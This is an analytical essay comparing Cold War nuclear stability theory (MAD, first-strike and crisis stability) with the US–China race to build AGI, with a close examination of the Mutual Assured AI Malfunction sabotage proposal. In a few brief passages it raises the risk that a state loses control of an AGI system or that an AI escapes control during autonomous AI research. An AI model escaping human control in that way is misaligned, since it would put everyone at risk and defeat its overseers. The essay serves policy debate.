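# Do Nuclear Stability Concepts Apply to the Race to Build AGI?

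## What did stability mean in nuclear strategy?

The United States and China are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Some analysts expect that whichever state builds AGI first will gain a decisive military advantage, and since 2025 they have been asking whether that prospect would give its rival a reason to attack. Many of them use terms from nuclear strategy. One proposal, named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction, is for rivals to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

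AGI has no agreed definition. Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, and RAND, an American policy research organization, left the term open when they commissioned the papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Most of the papers define it in roughly the same way, as a system that does valuable tasks at least as well as a person, across a general range of work and with some autonomy. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI models. An AI project is everything a state or firm puts into building frontier AI: its data centers, chips, power supply and people, and the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

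### From surprise attack to stability

A nuclear first strike is an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them. A second strike is the rival's retaliation with its surviving weapons. A country has a survivable force, also called a secure second strike, if enough of its weapons would survive any first strike for it to retaliate. When both sides have such a force, each can destroy the other even after being attacked, a situation strategists call mutual assured destruction (MAD).

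These ideas took more than a decade to settle. In a chapter of Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), Michael Gerson traces them to two books of 1946. Bernard Brodie saw the atomic bomb as a threat to cities and thought that certain retaliation would make aggression pointless. William Borden expected an attacker to strike the other side's bombers before its cities. Borden's worry soon looked more urgent, even though the United States had 428 atomic weapons in 1951 and the Soviet Union had 25. A RAND team under Albert Wohlstetter calculated that 120 Soviet bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the B-47 bombers that the Air Force would move to overseas bases in preparation for war, where they would be parked close together, next to their fuel tanks and repair shops.

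President Eisenhower's interim plan was to launch American bombers if he had sufficient warning of a Soviet attack, which would save them and might destroy Soviet bombers before they took off. But this gave the Soviets one more reason to fear an American attack, and so to hurry their own. In 1955 he proposed "Open Skies," under which each country would give the other blueprints of its military establishment and let it take aerial photographs. Gerson sees in this proposal the beginnings of the later idea that each side is safer when the other feels safe too. The Soviets refused, partly because an attacker also needs detailed knowledge of its rival's bases.

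Wohlstetter (1958) brought the argument to a wide public in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which *Foreign Affairs* published in January 1959. "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it", he wrote, and even a large arsenal might not be able to, so two nuclear arsenals do not necessarily cancel each other out. The journalist Richard Rovere had claimed that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers could hold off an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten bombers were in ten separate, very strong shelters, the chance of one of them surviving the attack on it would be about one in a million.

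Surviving an attack was also only one of six hurdles he set for a retaliatory force. The force had to be affordable and safe to run in peacetime. After an attack, someone had to decide to retaliate and get the order through. The weapons then had to reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past fighters and missiles, and destroy targets that the enemy might have sheltered or evacuated. A system that did well at one hurdle often did badly at another. Polaris submarines were good at hiding, but an enemy might jam the long-distance radio link or destroy the communication centers that would send the order. Dispersing bombers helped up to a point, but one missile costing perhaps $16 million could destroy a squadron costing about half a billion dollars over five years.

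He acknowledged that protecting forces from attack could make accidents more likely, because alert, dispersed and mobile forces offer more chances for something to go wrong. One partial remedy was the "fail-safe" procedure, under which bombers took off on serious warning and turned back unless they received an order to continue, so a plane whose radio failed during a false alarm would return home.

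Wohlstetter compared a world in which neither side had a protected force to a Western gun duel. Each gunman can escape unharmed by shooting first, and has little hope of surviving otherwise.

Thomas Schelling, the economist most closely associated with the idea of stability, recalled the effect of this paper in his foreword to Colby and Gerson. He explained that the word "stable" came from elementary physics, where a stable equilibrium recovers when disturbed and an unstable one falls apart. "Delicate" was a synonym for unstable. Early in 1961 Schelling and Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*, which grew out of an MIT summer study program. They open by complaining that modern weapons may give an enormous advantage to whichever side starts a war. They gave arms control three aims, which the Stimson Center calls canonical: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to keep down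 the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the scope and violence of a war if one occurs.

Disarmament itself isn't one of the three aims. An agreement could leave both arsenals large and still serve the first aim, as long as it left less reason to shoot first. In a *Daedalus* essay, Schelling (2005) wanted to escape what he saw as the confines of "disarmament" and explore the whole field of "military collaboration with potential enemies".

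According to Schelling, the United States put much of this into practice. It kept a share of its bombers in the air. It gave up the Atlas and Titan missiles, which could take longer to fuel than a Soviet missile took to arrive, in favor of solid-fuel Minuteman missiles in hardened silos and Polaris missiles in submarines. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that he was pleased to see the Soviets building invulnerable forces. When some senators asked why he wouldn't rather have the enemy open to attack, he answered that the Soviets could not possibly think of attacking unless they believed themselves vulnerable to an American strike.

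### Three kinds of stability

Early strategists said just "stability" and were mostly thinking of the danger of a crisis. The term's meaning loosened as it spread. James Acton, in his chapter for Colby and Gerson, reports three senses that the American arms negotiator Edward Warner identified. In the narrowest, strategic stability means that nobody has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. In a broader sense, it means that nuclear-armed states are not fighting each other, and in the broadest, that the region or the world is peaceful and harmonious. Acton complains that arguments about issues such as missile defense go nowhere when each party has a different sense in mind.

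The narrower terms are also defined inconsistently. According to CISSM, the security studies center at the University of Maryland, Cold War experts generally took crisis stability to mean first-strike stability. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Contemplating Strategic Stability* treats strategic stability as crisis stability, often with arms-race stability added. In RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989), Glenn Kent and David Thaler defined the term as a condition in which neither superpower thinks the other side's forces give that side a motive to strike first in a crisis. For Acton, first-strike stability concerns only the technical characteristics of the weapons, such as silo hardness and missile accuracy. Karpavičiūtė's *Strategic Stability* (2019) treats first-strike, crisis and arms-race stability as three separate but connected domains.

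Keeping them apart is the most useful practice, because the three can come and go separately:

- First-strike stability is about forces. It holds when the weapons on both sides are such that striking first brings too little gain to be worth it.
- Crisis stability is about a confrontation. It holds when a tense standoff does not itself give either side reason to attack for fear of being attacked.
- Arms-race stability is about building. It holds when neither side can gain a lasting advantage by building more, so neither feels pressed to.

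Strategic stability, the umbrella term, means that no side has reason to start a war by striking first or to keep building up its forces. This is close to Warner's narrowest definition.

Acton's own definitions are narrower still. He calls a crisis unstable only if a side would use nuclear weapons first *out of fear that the other is about to*. A state that uses them first because it is losing a conventional war doesn't count. He likewise limits arms-race instability to buildups driven by fear that an opponent could gain a meaningful advantage by striking first in a crisis. That excludes arms built for prestige or to please an industry. It also excludes competition in which each side's spending simply responds to the other's, which is the subject of the physicist Lewis Richardson's arms-race equations.

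Acton also warns that much Chinese writing treats balance and symmetry as part of strategic stability. Some of it concludes that the classic theory doesn't apply directly to two powers as unequal as China and the United States.

### A hundred silos a side

The effect of forces on the temptation to strike is easiest to see with numbers. Analysts were doing such calculations by October 1958, when the top-secret paper *Stability* (1958) set out a mathematical model of missile forces attacking one another. A much simpler model is enough to show the effect.

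Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and a warhead aimed at a silo destroys the missile inside with probability 0.8, independently of the others. First, suppose each missile carries one warhead. An attacker that fires all 100 destroys 80 missiles on average, leaving the defender with 20 and itself with none. The attacker also ends up behind if it fires fewer, because each missile it fires destroys only 0.8 missiles on average. If it fires *n* missiles, it keeps 100 − *n*, while the defender keeps an average of 100 − 0.8*n*, which is always more.

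If each missile instead carries ten warheads, the attacker can aim two at each silo by firing only 20 missiles. A silo survives both with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the attacker can expect to destroy 96 of the 100. That leaves the attacker with 80 missiles and the defender with 4, and each missile fired has destroyed almost five. Adding warheads has shifted the advantage to whoever strikes first, even though the number of missiles and the accuracy of the warheads haven't changed.

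| Forces on each side | Attacker fires | Defender's missiles left (average) | Attacker's missiles left | Chance that no defending missile survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 missiles, 1 warhead each | 100 | 20 | 0 | practically nil |
| 100 missiles, 10 warheads each, two per silo | 20 | 4 | 80 | about 2% |
| 100 missiles, 10 warheads each, three per silo | 30 | 0.8 | 70 | about 45% |
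| 50 missiles, 10 warheads each, two per silo | 10 | 2 | 40 | about 13% |

In the last row, both sides halve their missiles, which leaves the defender worse off. Only two of the defender's missiles survive on average, and the chance that none survive rises from about 2 percent to about 13 percent. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) found no undue instability in the real American and Soviet forces of the day. But they warned that there, too, merely reducing the forces would do little for stability and might harm it, because the types of weapon and their basing mattered more than the totals.

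Basing also affects how many missiles survive. If each side in the ten-warhead case moves 20 of its missiles to submarines that the attacker can't find, an attack with two warheads on each of the remaining 80 silos leaves the defender about 23 missiles instead of 4.

Missile defense can make striking first more attractive. A system that could stop 40 warheads would be nearly useless against a full salvo of 1,000, but it might be enough against the 40 warheads on the four missiles that survive a first strike. Such a defense is therefore most useful to a side that has already attacked. This reasoning underlies the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. For the same reason, Kent and Thaler (1990) found in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* that nationwide defenses that compete with the other side's offense generally erode first-strike stability. Concern about missiles with many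 warheads also persisted. Acton notes that the American nuclear posture review of 2010 favored removing the extra warheads from land-based missiles to reduce either side's incentive to strike first.

In this example, the four surviving missiles, with ten warheads each, could still destroy forty cities. A leader choosing between peace and losing forty cities would choose peace, whatever the ratio of missiles afterwards. The ratio starts to matter when the leader no longer believes peace is possible and has to choose between striking first and facing 40 warheads, or waiting and facing 1,000.

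### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling analyzed this situation in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) under the name "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Each side may prefer peace to any war, and may even know that the other does. But each can still worry that the other, fearing an attack, will strike first.

This reasoning can be stated precisely as a small game in which each side either waits or strikes. The numbers are illustrative payoffs for one side, and the rival's payoffs are symmetric.

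| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Wait** | 0 | −5 |
| **Strike** | −2 | −4 |

Peace is the best outcome for both sides. If one side strikes a rival that would have waited, it loses 2, because the rival retaliates with its surviving weapons. A side that is struck first loses 5, and if both strike at once, each loses 4. Let *p* be the probability that one side assigns to the rival's striking.

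Waiting yields −5*p* on average.

Striking yields −4*p* − 2(1 − *p*), which comes to −2 − 2*p*.

Striking is better when −2 − 2*p* > −5*p*, or *p* > 2/3. A side that puts the chance of attack at 0.5 should wait, because its expected payoff is −2.5 from waiting and −3 from striking. If a faulty radar or a misread troop movement raises that estimate to 0.7, the expected payoff is −3.5 from waiting and −3.4 from striking, so the side strikes a rival that may have had no intention of attacking.

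Fear of an attack can also reinforce itself. If one side sees the other putting its forces on alert, it may decide that an attack is more likely and go on alert too, which gives the other side reason to raise its own estimate. The game has two stable outcomes, one where both sides wait because each expects the other to wait, and one where both strike because each expects a strike. The payoffs don't guarantee that the players will end up in the better outcome, where both wait.

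The threshold depends on *a*, the cost of striking a rival that would have waited, and *b*, the extra loss from being struck first instead of striking at the same moment. A side strikes when *p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*). In the table, *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, so the threshold is two thirds. If both forces are so exposed that *a* is only 1 and *b* is 3, the threshold drops to one quarter, and moderate fear of an attack could be enough to trigger a strike. If both forces are fully survivable, *b* is zero, the threshold is 1, and no degree of fear makes striking the better choice. McNamara's answer to the senators can be put in the same terms. A safer Soviet force did not lower the American *b*, but it raised the American *a*, so Moscow had less reason to fear an American first strike.

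The payoffs come from the missile example, and *p* depends on the politics of the moment. In the game, a perfectly survivable force is enough for crisis stability. Acton is more cautious and considers first-strike stability necessary but not sufficient for crisis stability, because leaders under pressure may miscalculate, take bad advice or misread the other side. He also thinks a frightened state is less likely to attempt a disarming attack than to use a few weapons to try to scare its opponent into backing down, a decision that counting surviving silos does not capture.

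In June 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union put the core of this theory into a joint statement on future arms negotiations. They agreed to remove "incentives for a first nuclear strike" and to give priority to "highly survivable systems". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which argues against racing to superintelligence, describes the statement as the only formal agreement on strategic stability to date. It is the nearest thing to an official definition, and PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) notes that Warner's narrowest sense of the term stays close to it.

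### Did the theory fit the Cold War?

Historians have been more skeptical of the theory than strategists have. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, argues that its founders relied on caricatures of the past. They treated Pearl Harbor as an attack without warning, although Washington had been making demands on Japan that all sides understood made war very likely. They thought mobilization timetables had set off the war in 1914, which most historians now attribute to a deliberate political process. The most intense arms race of the mid-nineteenth century, the naval race between Britain and France, came nowhere near a war between them. Gavin also points out that the superpowers reached their basic understanding over Europe in 1963, while the United States still had overwhelming nuclear superiority. Détente broke down after the treaties of 1972 had supposedly secured stability.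 He argues only that politics mattered more than stability, not that stability caused the breakdown.

Gavin's other complaint concerns what states want. In July 1961, at the height of the Berlin crisis, President Kennedy read a memo in which Schelling advised that any nuclear weapons used over Berlin should serve to raise the risk to Moscow, and that destroying targets should be incidental. Paul Nitze, a senior defense official, saw that if the Americans used 3 weapons, the Soviets might use 6, then it would be 12, until one side decided to launch a large-scale first strike. So Schelling, the theorist of stability, was also recommending the deliberate manipulation of risk. Gavin thinks the contradiction was built into American policy. The United States had promised to defend West Germany against a stronger conventional army, and the promise was hard to believe if Washington fully accepted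 its own vulnerability. After 1972 it spent heavily on accurate new missiles such as the MX and the Trident D-5, which made sense mainly for attacking Soviet forces.

Acton's chapter, written more than a decade earlier, contains a good reply to the first complaint. Schelling argued that reciprocal fear can break relations that are already badly strained, not that it was the only or even the main cause of nuclear war. Politics causes the crisis, and each side's forces help determine how dangerous it is. Gavin's evidence about 1914 and 1941 mostly doesn't contradict that claim. The second complaint is harder to answer because it could hold even if the theory is right. A state with commitments far from home may understand stability perfectly well and still not want too much of it.

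### Preventive and preemptive attack

The game includes each side's fear of an immediate attack but leaves out the future. A state makes a preemptive attack because it believes its rival is about to attack. It makes a preventive attack because it expects its rival to be stronger later, and it may do this even if the rival has no plans to attack.

Gerson shows in Colby and Gerson that American policy in the early Cold War treated preventive war and preemption very differently. NSC-68, an influential 1950 policy paper, rejected preventive war as "generally unacceptable to Americans", but within a few years preemption became a key feature of the war plans. Preventive war remained tempting. In 1955 a panel under James Killian, the president of MIT, told Eisenhower that the United States would soon have a decisive advantage for a few years, and that its superiority might never be as great again.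 The panel wanted further study of how best to use that period. It expected MAD to follow, probably in the mid-1960s, and described it as a period of "instability", whereas later strategists would call it stable.

Preemptive and preventive motives also call for different remedies. Survivable forces remove the motive for preemption because striking first gains little. They do much less against a preventive motive if a state fears that its forces, though survivable now, will be vulnerable to future weapons.

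Writing on AI often blurs the distinction between preemptive and preventive attacks. Katzke and Futerman call an attack that a rival might make on an unfinished American superintelligence project, for instance on its data centers and chip plants, preemptive because it would have to come before the system existed. In the stricter usage it would be preventive, because the rival fears what the project's owner could do with the system later, not an imminent attack.

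## What would count as a first strike in a race to build AGI?

A nuclear first strike has an obvious attacker and target, and it leaves the victim with fewer weapons for retaliation. Writers on the race to AGI apply the idea to three different acts: attacking the rival's AI project, disarming the rival with weapons that AGI has made possible, and reaching AGI first. They don't always say which act they mean. The choice affects most other conclusions, including whether a well-protected data center makes war more or less likely.

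### Attacking the rival's project

A first strike would most likely come from a state that expects to lose the race. Karl Mueller of RAND, in a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, adds that a state that already had AGI might attack to keep its lead. He considers preventive attack the path to war most relevant to the AGI race. The targets could be labs, chip plants, data centers, power supplies, the models, or people, from researchers to investors. The means include missile strikes, cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination, threats and psychological warfare. States have used or considered nearly all of these methods to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

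An attack on a rival's AI data centers would leave the rival far better armed than a nuclear first strike would. The rival would keep its nuclear and conventional forces and most of its know-how. A nuclear attacker destroys missiles so that they can't hit its own territory. Destroying data centers doesn't protect the attacker in this way, because the rival's missiles and hackers are elsewhere and could still hit the attacker's data centers. At best, it delays weapons that the rival's project might have produced later.

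The victim could therefore retaliate with everything it has. Mueller thinks deterring such an attack would probably require threatening the attacker with greater harm than damage to its AI sector. This makes sense, since a state that attacks because it is behind has less to lose if each side destroys the other's data centers.

Some proposals call for states to enforce rules by threatening AI projects. Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at OpenAI, writes in the same volume that a coalition might threaten military action if a state broke agreed standards and its AI work posed a clear and imminent threat. He distinguishes this from a preemptive strike because the standards would be well defined and the state would have violated them. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an earlier call for the signatories of an AI agreement to be willing to destroy a rogue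 data center by airstrike. Such a policy depends on other states being able to detect a certain level of AI progress and stop it in time to prevent smarter-than-human systems.

### Disarming the rival with weapons that AGI supplies

In a disarming attack, the state that has AGI targets its rival's means of retaliation, whose vulnerability worried Wohlstetter in the 1950s. Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a state has a decisive advantage if it can incapacitate all other states' nuclear arsenals at the same time without suffering unacceptable damage in return. This standard is demanding, since an American system that could disarm China but not Russia would not meet it.

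Pimpale expects AI-assisted research to make it practical to find submarines and mobile launchers and to guide missiles more precisely. According to an article in Lawfare, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested that superintelligent systems could locate an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny autonomous drones. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, considers a "wonder weapon" that could break through cyber defenses and disable command-and-control systems.

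The political scientist James Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, adds that a perfect or nearly perfect defense against nuclear attack would protect its owner from retaliation just as surely as destroying the rival's weapons would. He also notes that disabling a command system would disarm the victim only temporarily, so the attacker would have to follow up with a physical attack or overthrow its government.

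After a successful attack of this kind, the victim would have little or nothing left to retaliate with. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) describes a defender in this position as at the mercy of the aggressor. According to the Lawfare article, if Aschenbrenner is right, the first nuclear-armed nation to get AGI would soon be the only one, and could demand tribute from the others.

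First strike, survivable force and second strike keep their nuclear meanings here, and only the attacker's tools are new. Fearon doubts that AGI could ever supply such tools, but fear of them may be enough to cause a war. Brundage warns that a state might think it had to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralizing its deterrent. It might aim that strike at the rival's AI project.

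### Getting there first

Other analysts treat winning the race as the decisive move in itself, even though no weapon is fired. The losing state still has its whole arsenal, but may believe that it will soon be useless. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes this as a bid for "strategic monopoly", and compares a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), which defends that paper, goes further and argues that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war".

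Their claim concerns superintelligence, and they reject "AGI" as too vague a threshold for threats of sabotage. The gap between rivals' capabilities also matters more than when either reaches superintelligence. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that getting there a week before China would not automatically make the United States supreme.

A short lead in time could still become a wide gap in capability if AI systems took over AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on possibly doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) put China about six months behind the United States. A six-month lead would amount to five years of progress at the old pace if the leader did a decade's research in a year, or sixty years if it did that much in a month. Both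 figures assume that the faster pace lasts for the whole six months and that the rival can't steal the results.

Mueller lists four capabilities that people have claimed AGI would give the winner: offensive weapons that other states can't stop, defenses that even a nuclear strike can't penetrate, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating rivals' politics. The offensive weapons and the defenses would make a disarming attack possible. Growth is a separate route to dominance, but Fearon doesn't think it works against a nuclear-armed state. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population, 7 percent of the US population, and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. If economic size doesn't help against North Korea, an AGI-driven boom shouldn't help much against China or the United States.

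If Fearon is right, building AGI first would be decisive only if it led to a disarming weapon or a near-perfect defense. The one exception he allows is highly effective mind control, which he considers fanciful. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others, in which case no single event would resemble a first strike.

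Governments could still base policy on the belief that whoever gets AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage, whether or not it is true. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, see serious danger in an all-out race driven by this belief.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The MAIM proposal combines two of these acts. It treats an attempt to get there first as the aggression and an attack on the project as the response. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI. Their strategy has three parts: deterrence, nonproliferation (keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities out of the wrong hands), and competitiveness (not falling behind).

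Hendrycks and colleagues think one state's AGI project would put its rivals' survival at risk whether it succeeded or failed. If it succeeded, a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new "superweapons" faster than anyone else could respond, and might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Its rivals couldn't rely on promises that it would use this power peacefully. If the state lost control of its system, the AI might threaten everyone.

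The greatest concern in *Superintelligence Strategy* is "intelligence recursion", its term for fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. This could widen a lead very quickly, when human oversight would be at its weakest. Ordinary AI development, where people use AI tools in their research, doesn't pose the same threat.

Rivals would also have the means to interfere. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most labs is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a project needs to stay competitive. A state should therefore expect sabotage if it bids for dominance, and so decide not to try.

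States would respond in escalating steps, beginning with espionage, then covert sabotage that degrades a rival's training runs, then open cyberattacks. Physical strikes on data centers are among the most severe steps, and the authors think they would probably be unnecessary. Delaney gives a longer list that also includes assassinations of researchers and, most severe of all, nuclear strikes. He considers the steps much less likely as they become more severe.

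Several measures are supposed to keep the arrangement stable. States should make the escalation ladder known in advance, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a general war. They should tie their threats to specific dangers, above all recursion, and keep discussing where the lines are. They should put data centers far from cities and critical infrastructure, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They should also avoid hardening their projects in ways that would look like a drastic escalation. Over time, agreed verification, such as checks on where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centers, would supplement espionage. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this would hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states could move to something easier to verify.

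*Superintelligence Strategy* describes MAIM as the situation states are already in by default, and also recommends that they strengthen it. Its authors deny that they are advocating attacks. Wildeford and Delaney complain that the paper blurs the description with the recommendation, and a defender who replied beneath their article conceded that the paper could have been clearer. According to this defender, the paper claims that large AI projects are currently open to surveillance and sabotage, and that states should keep them that way even if technology makes projects easier to hide or protect.

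### How closely does it resemble MAD?

Hendrycks and colleagues compare MAIM to MAD because in both a state holds back from a forbidden move for fear of a ruinous response. Under MAD the forbidden move is an attack, and the threat works only if the threatening state's forces can survive it. MAIM instead threatens a response to a development project, which must remain vulnerable for the threat to work.

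Another version of the comparison is more favorable to MAIM. Like MAIM, MAD needs something to remain vulnerable. In MAD it is each side's cities, which is why the 1972 treaty limited missile defenses. If data centers are the equivalent of cities, and each side's hackers, saboteurs and missiles are the equivalent of the protected forces, then the advice against hardening AI projects looks a lot like the treaty.

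An AI project is like a city in that its owner values it, and like a missile in that rivals fear what it could do to them. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a superintelligence project would invite attack as an unprotected missile does, because it would be both dangerous and easy to destroy.

This is close to Mazarr's charge that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". He argues that the nuclear peace rested on secure second strikes, not on the constant threat of preemption he thinks MAIM would institutionalize. He also thinks the threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

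His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, reverses the policy. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Each would watch the other closely and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Each would also hide, disperse, harden and duplicate parts of its AI infrastructure, and keep the ability to retaliate with a wide range of tools.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAD is built around retaliation and MAIM around preemption, and they compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program. By the stricter usage, both are preventive rather than preemptive. They present the parallel with MAD as a teaching device and say that the case for MAIM rests on features particular to AI. They also point out that MAD has lasted even though reality has strained its assumptions in several ways.

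That is a fair defense against the charge of a bad analogy, but it doesn't settle the practical disagreement. Mazarr regards an attack on an AGI project as the first strike, so he wants projects that can survive one. Hendrycks and Khoja regard the bid for dominance as the aggression and sabotage as self-defense, so they want projects that can't survive sabotage. When Iskander Rehman and his RAND colleagues criticized threats of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive", Hendrycks and Khoja similarly replied that the description better fits the pursuit of total dominance.

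Delaney argues that the two positions call for very different security policies. People who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should want projects to go without the strongest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into them and sabotage them without missiles. People who prefer the race should want to harden data centers in advance and spread training across many sites.

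### Seven features of MAD

Wildeford and Delaney, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), test the analogy in more detail by naming seven features that make MAD work and looking for each one in MAIM. The last column of the table below shows what takes the place of the nuclear attack in each comparison.

| What makes MAD work | What they find in MAIM | What takes the place of the nuclear attack |
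| --- | --- | --- |
| A clear red line | Missing, because AI advances by degrees | The rival's AI development |
| A visible attack | Missing, because projects may be hidden or hard to assess | The rival's AI development |
| Clear attribution | Missing, because AI could imitate another state's methods | An attack made with AI |
| Retaliatory forces that survive | Unclear, because nobody knows what AI attacks will look like | An attack made with AI |
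| Retaliation that works | Unclear, because the victim might rebuild or move its project | The rival's AI development, with sabotage as the retaliation |
| Weapons that rarely escape control | Unclear, because an AI system might | Nothing |
| Mutual understanding of the rules | Missing so far | Nothing |

Wildeford and Delaney switch between two kinds of first strike in their list. The threat is a rival's progress in building AI when they discuss red lines, but an attack made with AI when they discuss attribution, where the problem is working out who did it. MAIM is meant to stop a project before anyone can use it for an attack, so their doubts about attribution and surviving forces count less against the proposal than they first appear to.

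Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar point in their reply, saying that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation because states would sabotage a project when they saw it as an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack. They add that it doesn't depend on attribution either, since the risk of sabotage can deter a project even if no one can prove who was responsible. They also answer that deterrence can work when red lines are somewhat ambiguous.

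The reply on attribution is only partly convincing. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that when other communication fails, early sabotage can be a way to tell a rival that it has crossed a line. That works only if the victim knows that sabotage caused its training run to fail and has a good idea who was responsible. Secret sabotage can slow a project down, but it doesn't communicate much to the rival.

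Wildeford and Delaney's more serious objection is that the victim could deter the saboteur. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Before attacking an American project, China would have to weigh the risk of nuclear war now against the risk of American domination later, and might decide to accept the risk of domination. The United States could strengthen this deterrent by committing to massive retaliation, hardening its projects and making their progress hard to assess.

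The objection is that MAD undermines MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja may be right that sabotage doesn't depend on retaliation, but the saboteur still has to worry about it. As long as nuclear deterrence holds, it protects everything on a rival's territory from open attack, including data centers. Covert sabotage partly avoids this problem because the victim may not know whom to punish. Secrecy therefore makes sabotage safer for the saboteur but less useful as a warning.

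### How reliable would the threat have to be?

There is also a difference in how much punishment the two threats involve. Suppose that a state gains *V* if it makes a forbidden move and nobody stops it, and loses *C* if the response succeeds, compared with not making the move at all. If the response succeeds with probability *s*, the move is worth making when

(1 − *s*)*V* > *sC*,

so the threat deters only if *s* > *V* / (*V* + *C*).

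For a nuclear first strike, *C* is the loss of the attacker's cities. If this is a hundred times as bad as victory would be good, a 1 percent chance of retaliation is enough to deter the attack. Under MAIM, the basic punishment is the loss of the project. If this is a twentieth as bad as success would be good, sabotage has to succeed more than 95 percent of the time to deter the state. These figures are only illustrative, but deterrence under MAIM requires much more certainty that the response will work than deterrence under MAD, unless the punishment goes well beyond the loss of the project.

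*C* may be very small. Hendrycks and Khoja cite an argument by Rehman and his colleagues that a state loses essentially the same thing by halting its program under threat as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong*, a LessWrong essay, argues that the gain from superintelligence could be enormous, even infinite, whereas under MAD a first strike brings only catastrophe. In the formula, the required reliability approaches 100 percent as *V* grows.

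Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. If states threaten sabotage specifically against recursion, a determined rival has a reason to choose a less risky method. It also has to devote resources to protection, which slows it down. If it then refuses to negotiate or accept any transparency, the others learn something about its intentions. This aim is more modest and easier to defend than the one in *Superintelligence Strategy*, where no power dares to attempt a grab for monopoly. States could still raise *C* by moving up the ladder, but the upper steps risk nuclear war.

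### The premises MAIM needs

In an IAPS analysis, Delaney reduces the argument to three premises and estimates how likely each one is. He considers the case where the United States leads and China sabotages it, though he thinks the logic applies to other pairs of rivals. Russia might even have more reason to attack than China, since it can't compete in AI by other means.

1. *China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone has superintelligence.* By this Delaney means that the Communist Party would lose power or that China would stop being a great power. In favor, automated research could turn a small lead into a large one, and a system that escaped American control would be just as bad for China. Against, nuclear deterrence might survive even superintelligence. Many influential people in China also doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence, so they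 might not see the danger in time. His estimate is 70 percent.

2. *If so, China will sabotage American AI development.* Delaney counts this premise as true if attacks delay the American effort by at least six months. He thinks that China would have little reason to trust American promises, because a state with a decisive advantage could later ignore them. But it would fear escalation, and it might expect to keep up by following quickly or stealing model weights. A strike on civilian AI projects would also be far outside current norms. His estimate is 60 percent.

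3. *If both hold, the United States will back down and not risk a world war.* The American public would care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, and China might agree to limit its own program in return. On the other hand, hawks might see a settlement as weakness, Washington might think China was bluffing, or the project might continue despite the attacks. His estimate is again 60 percent.

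Multiplying these estimates gives about a one in four chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25). Delaney doesn't need his assumption that the premises are largely independent, because each estimate is already conditional on the premises before it. The result is quite sensitive to the inputs, and would be about one in two if all three were 80 percent.

Delaney's second premise requires attacks that actually cause a delay, but a successful deterrent never has to be used. His 25 percent estimate is therefore closer to the chance that China attacks and the United States then gives way, which is coercion rather than deterrence. He allows that Washington might foresee this and decide not to race, at least not visibly. A full estimate of MAIM as a deterrent would have to include that case and could be higher.

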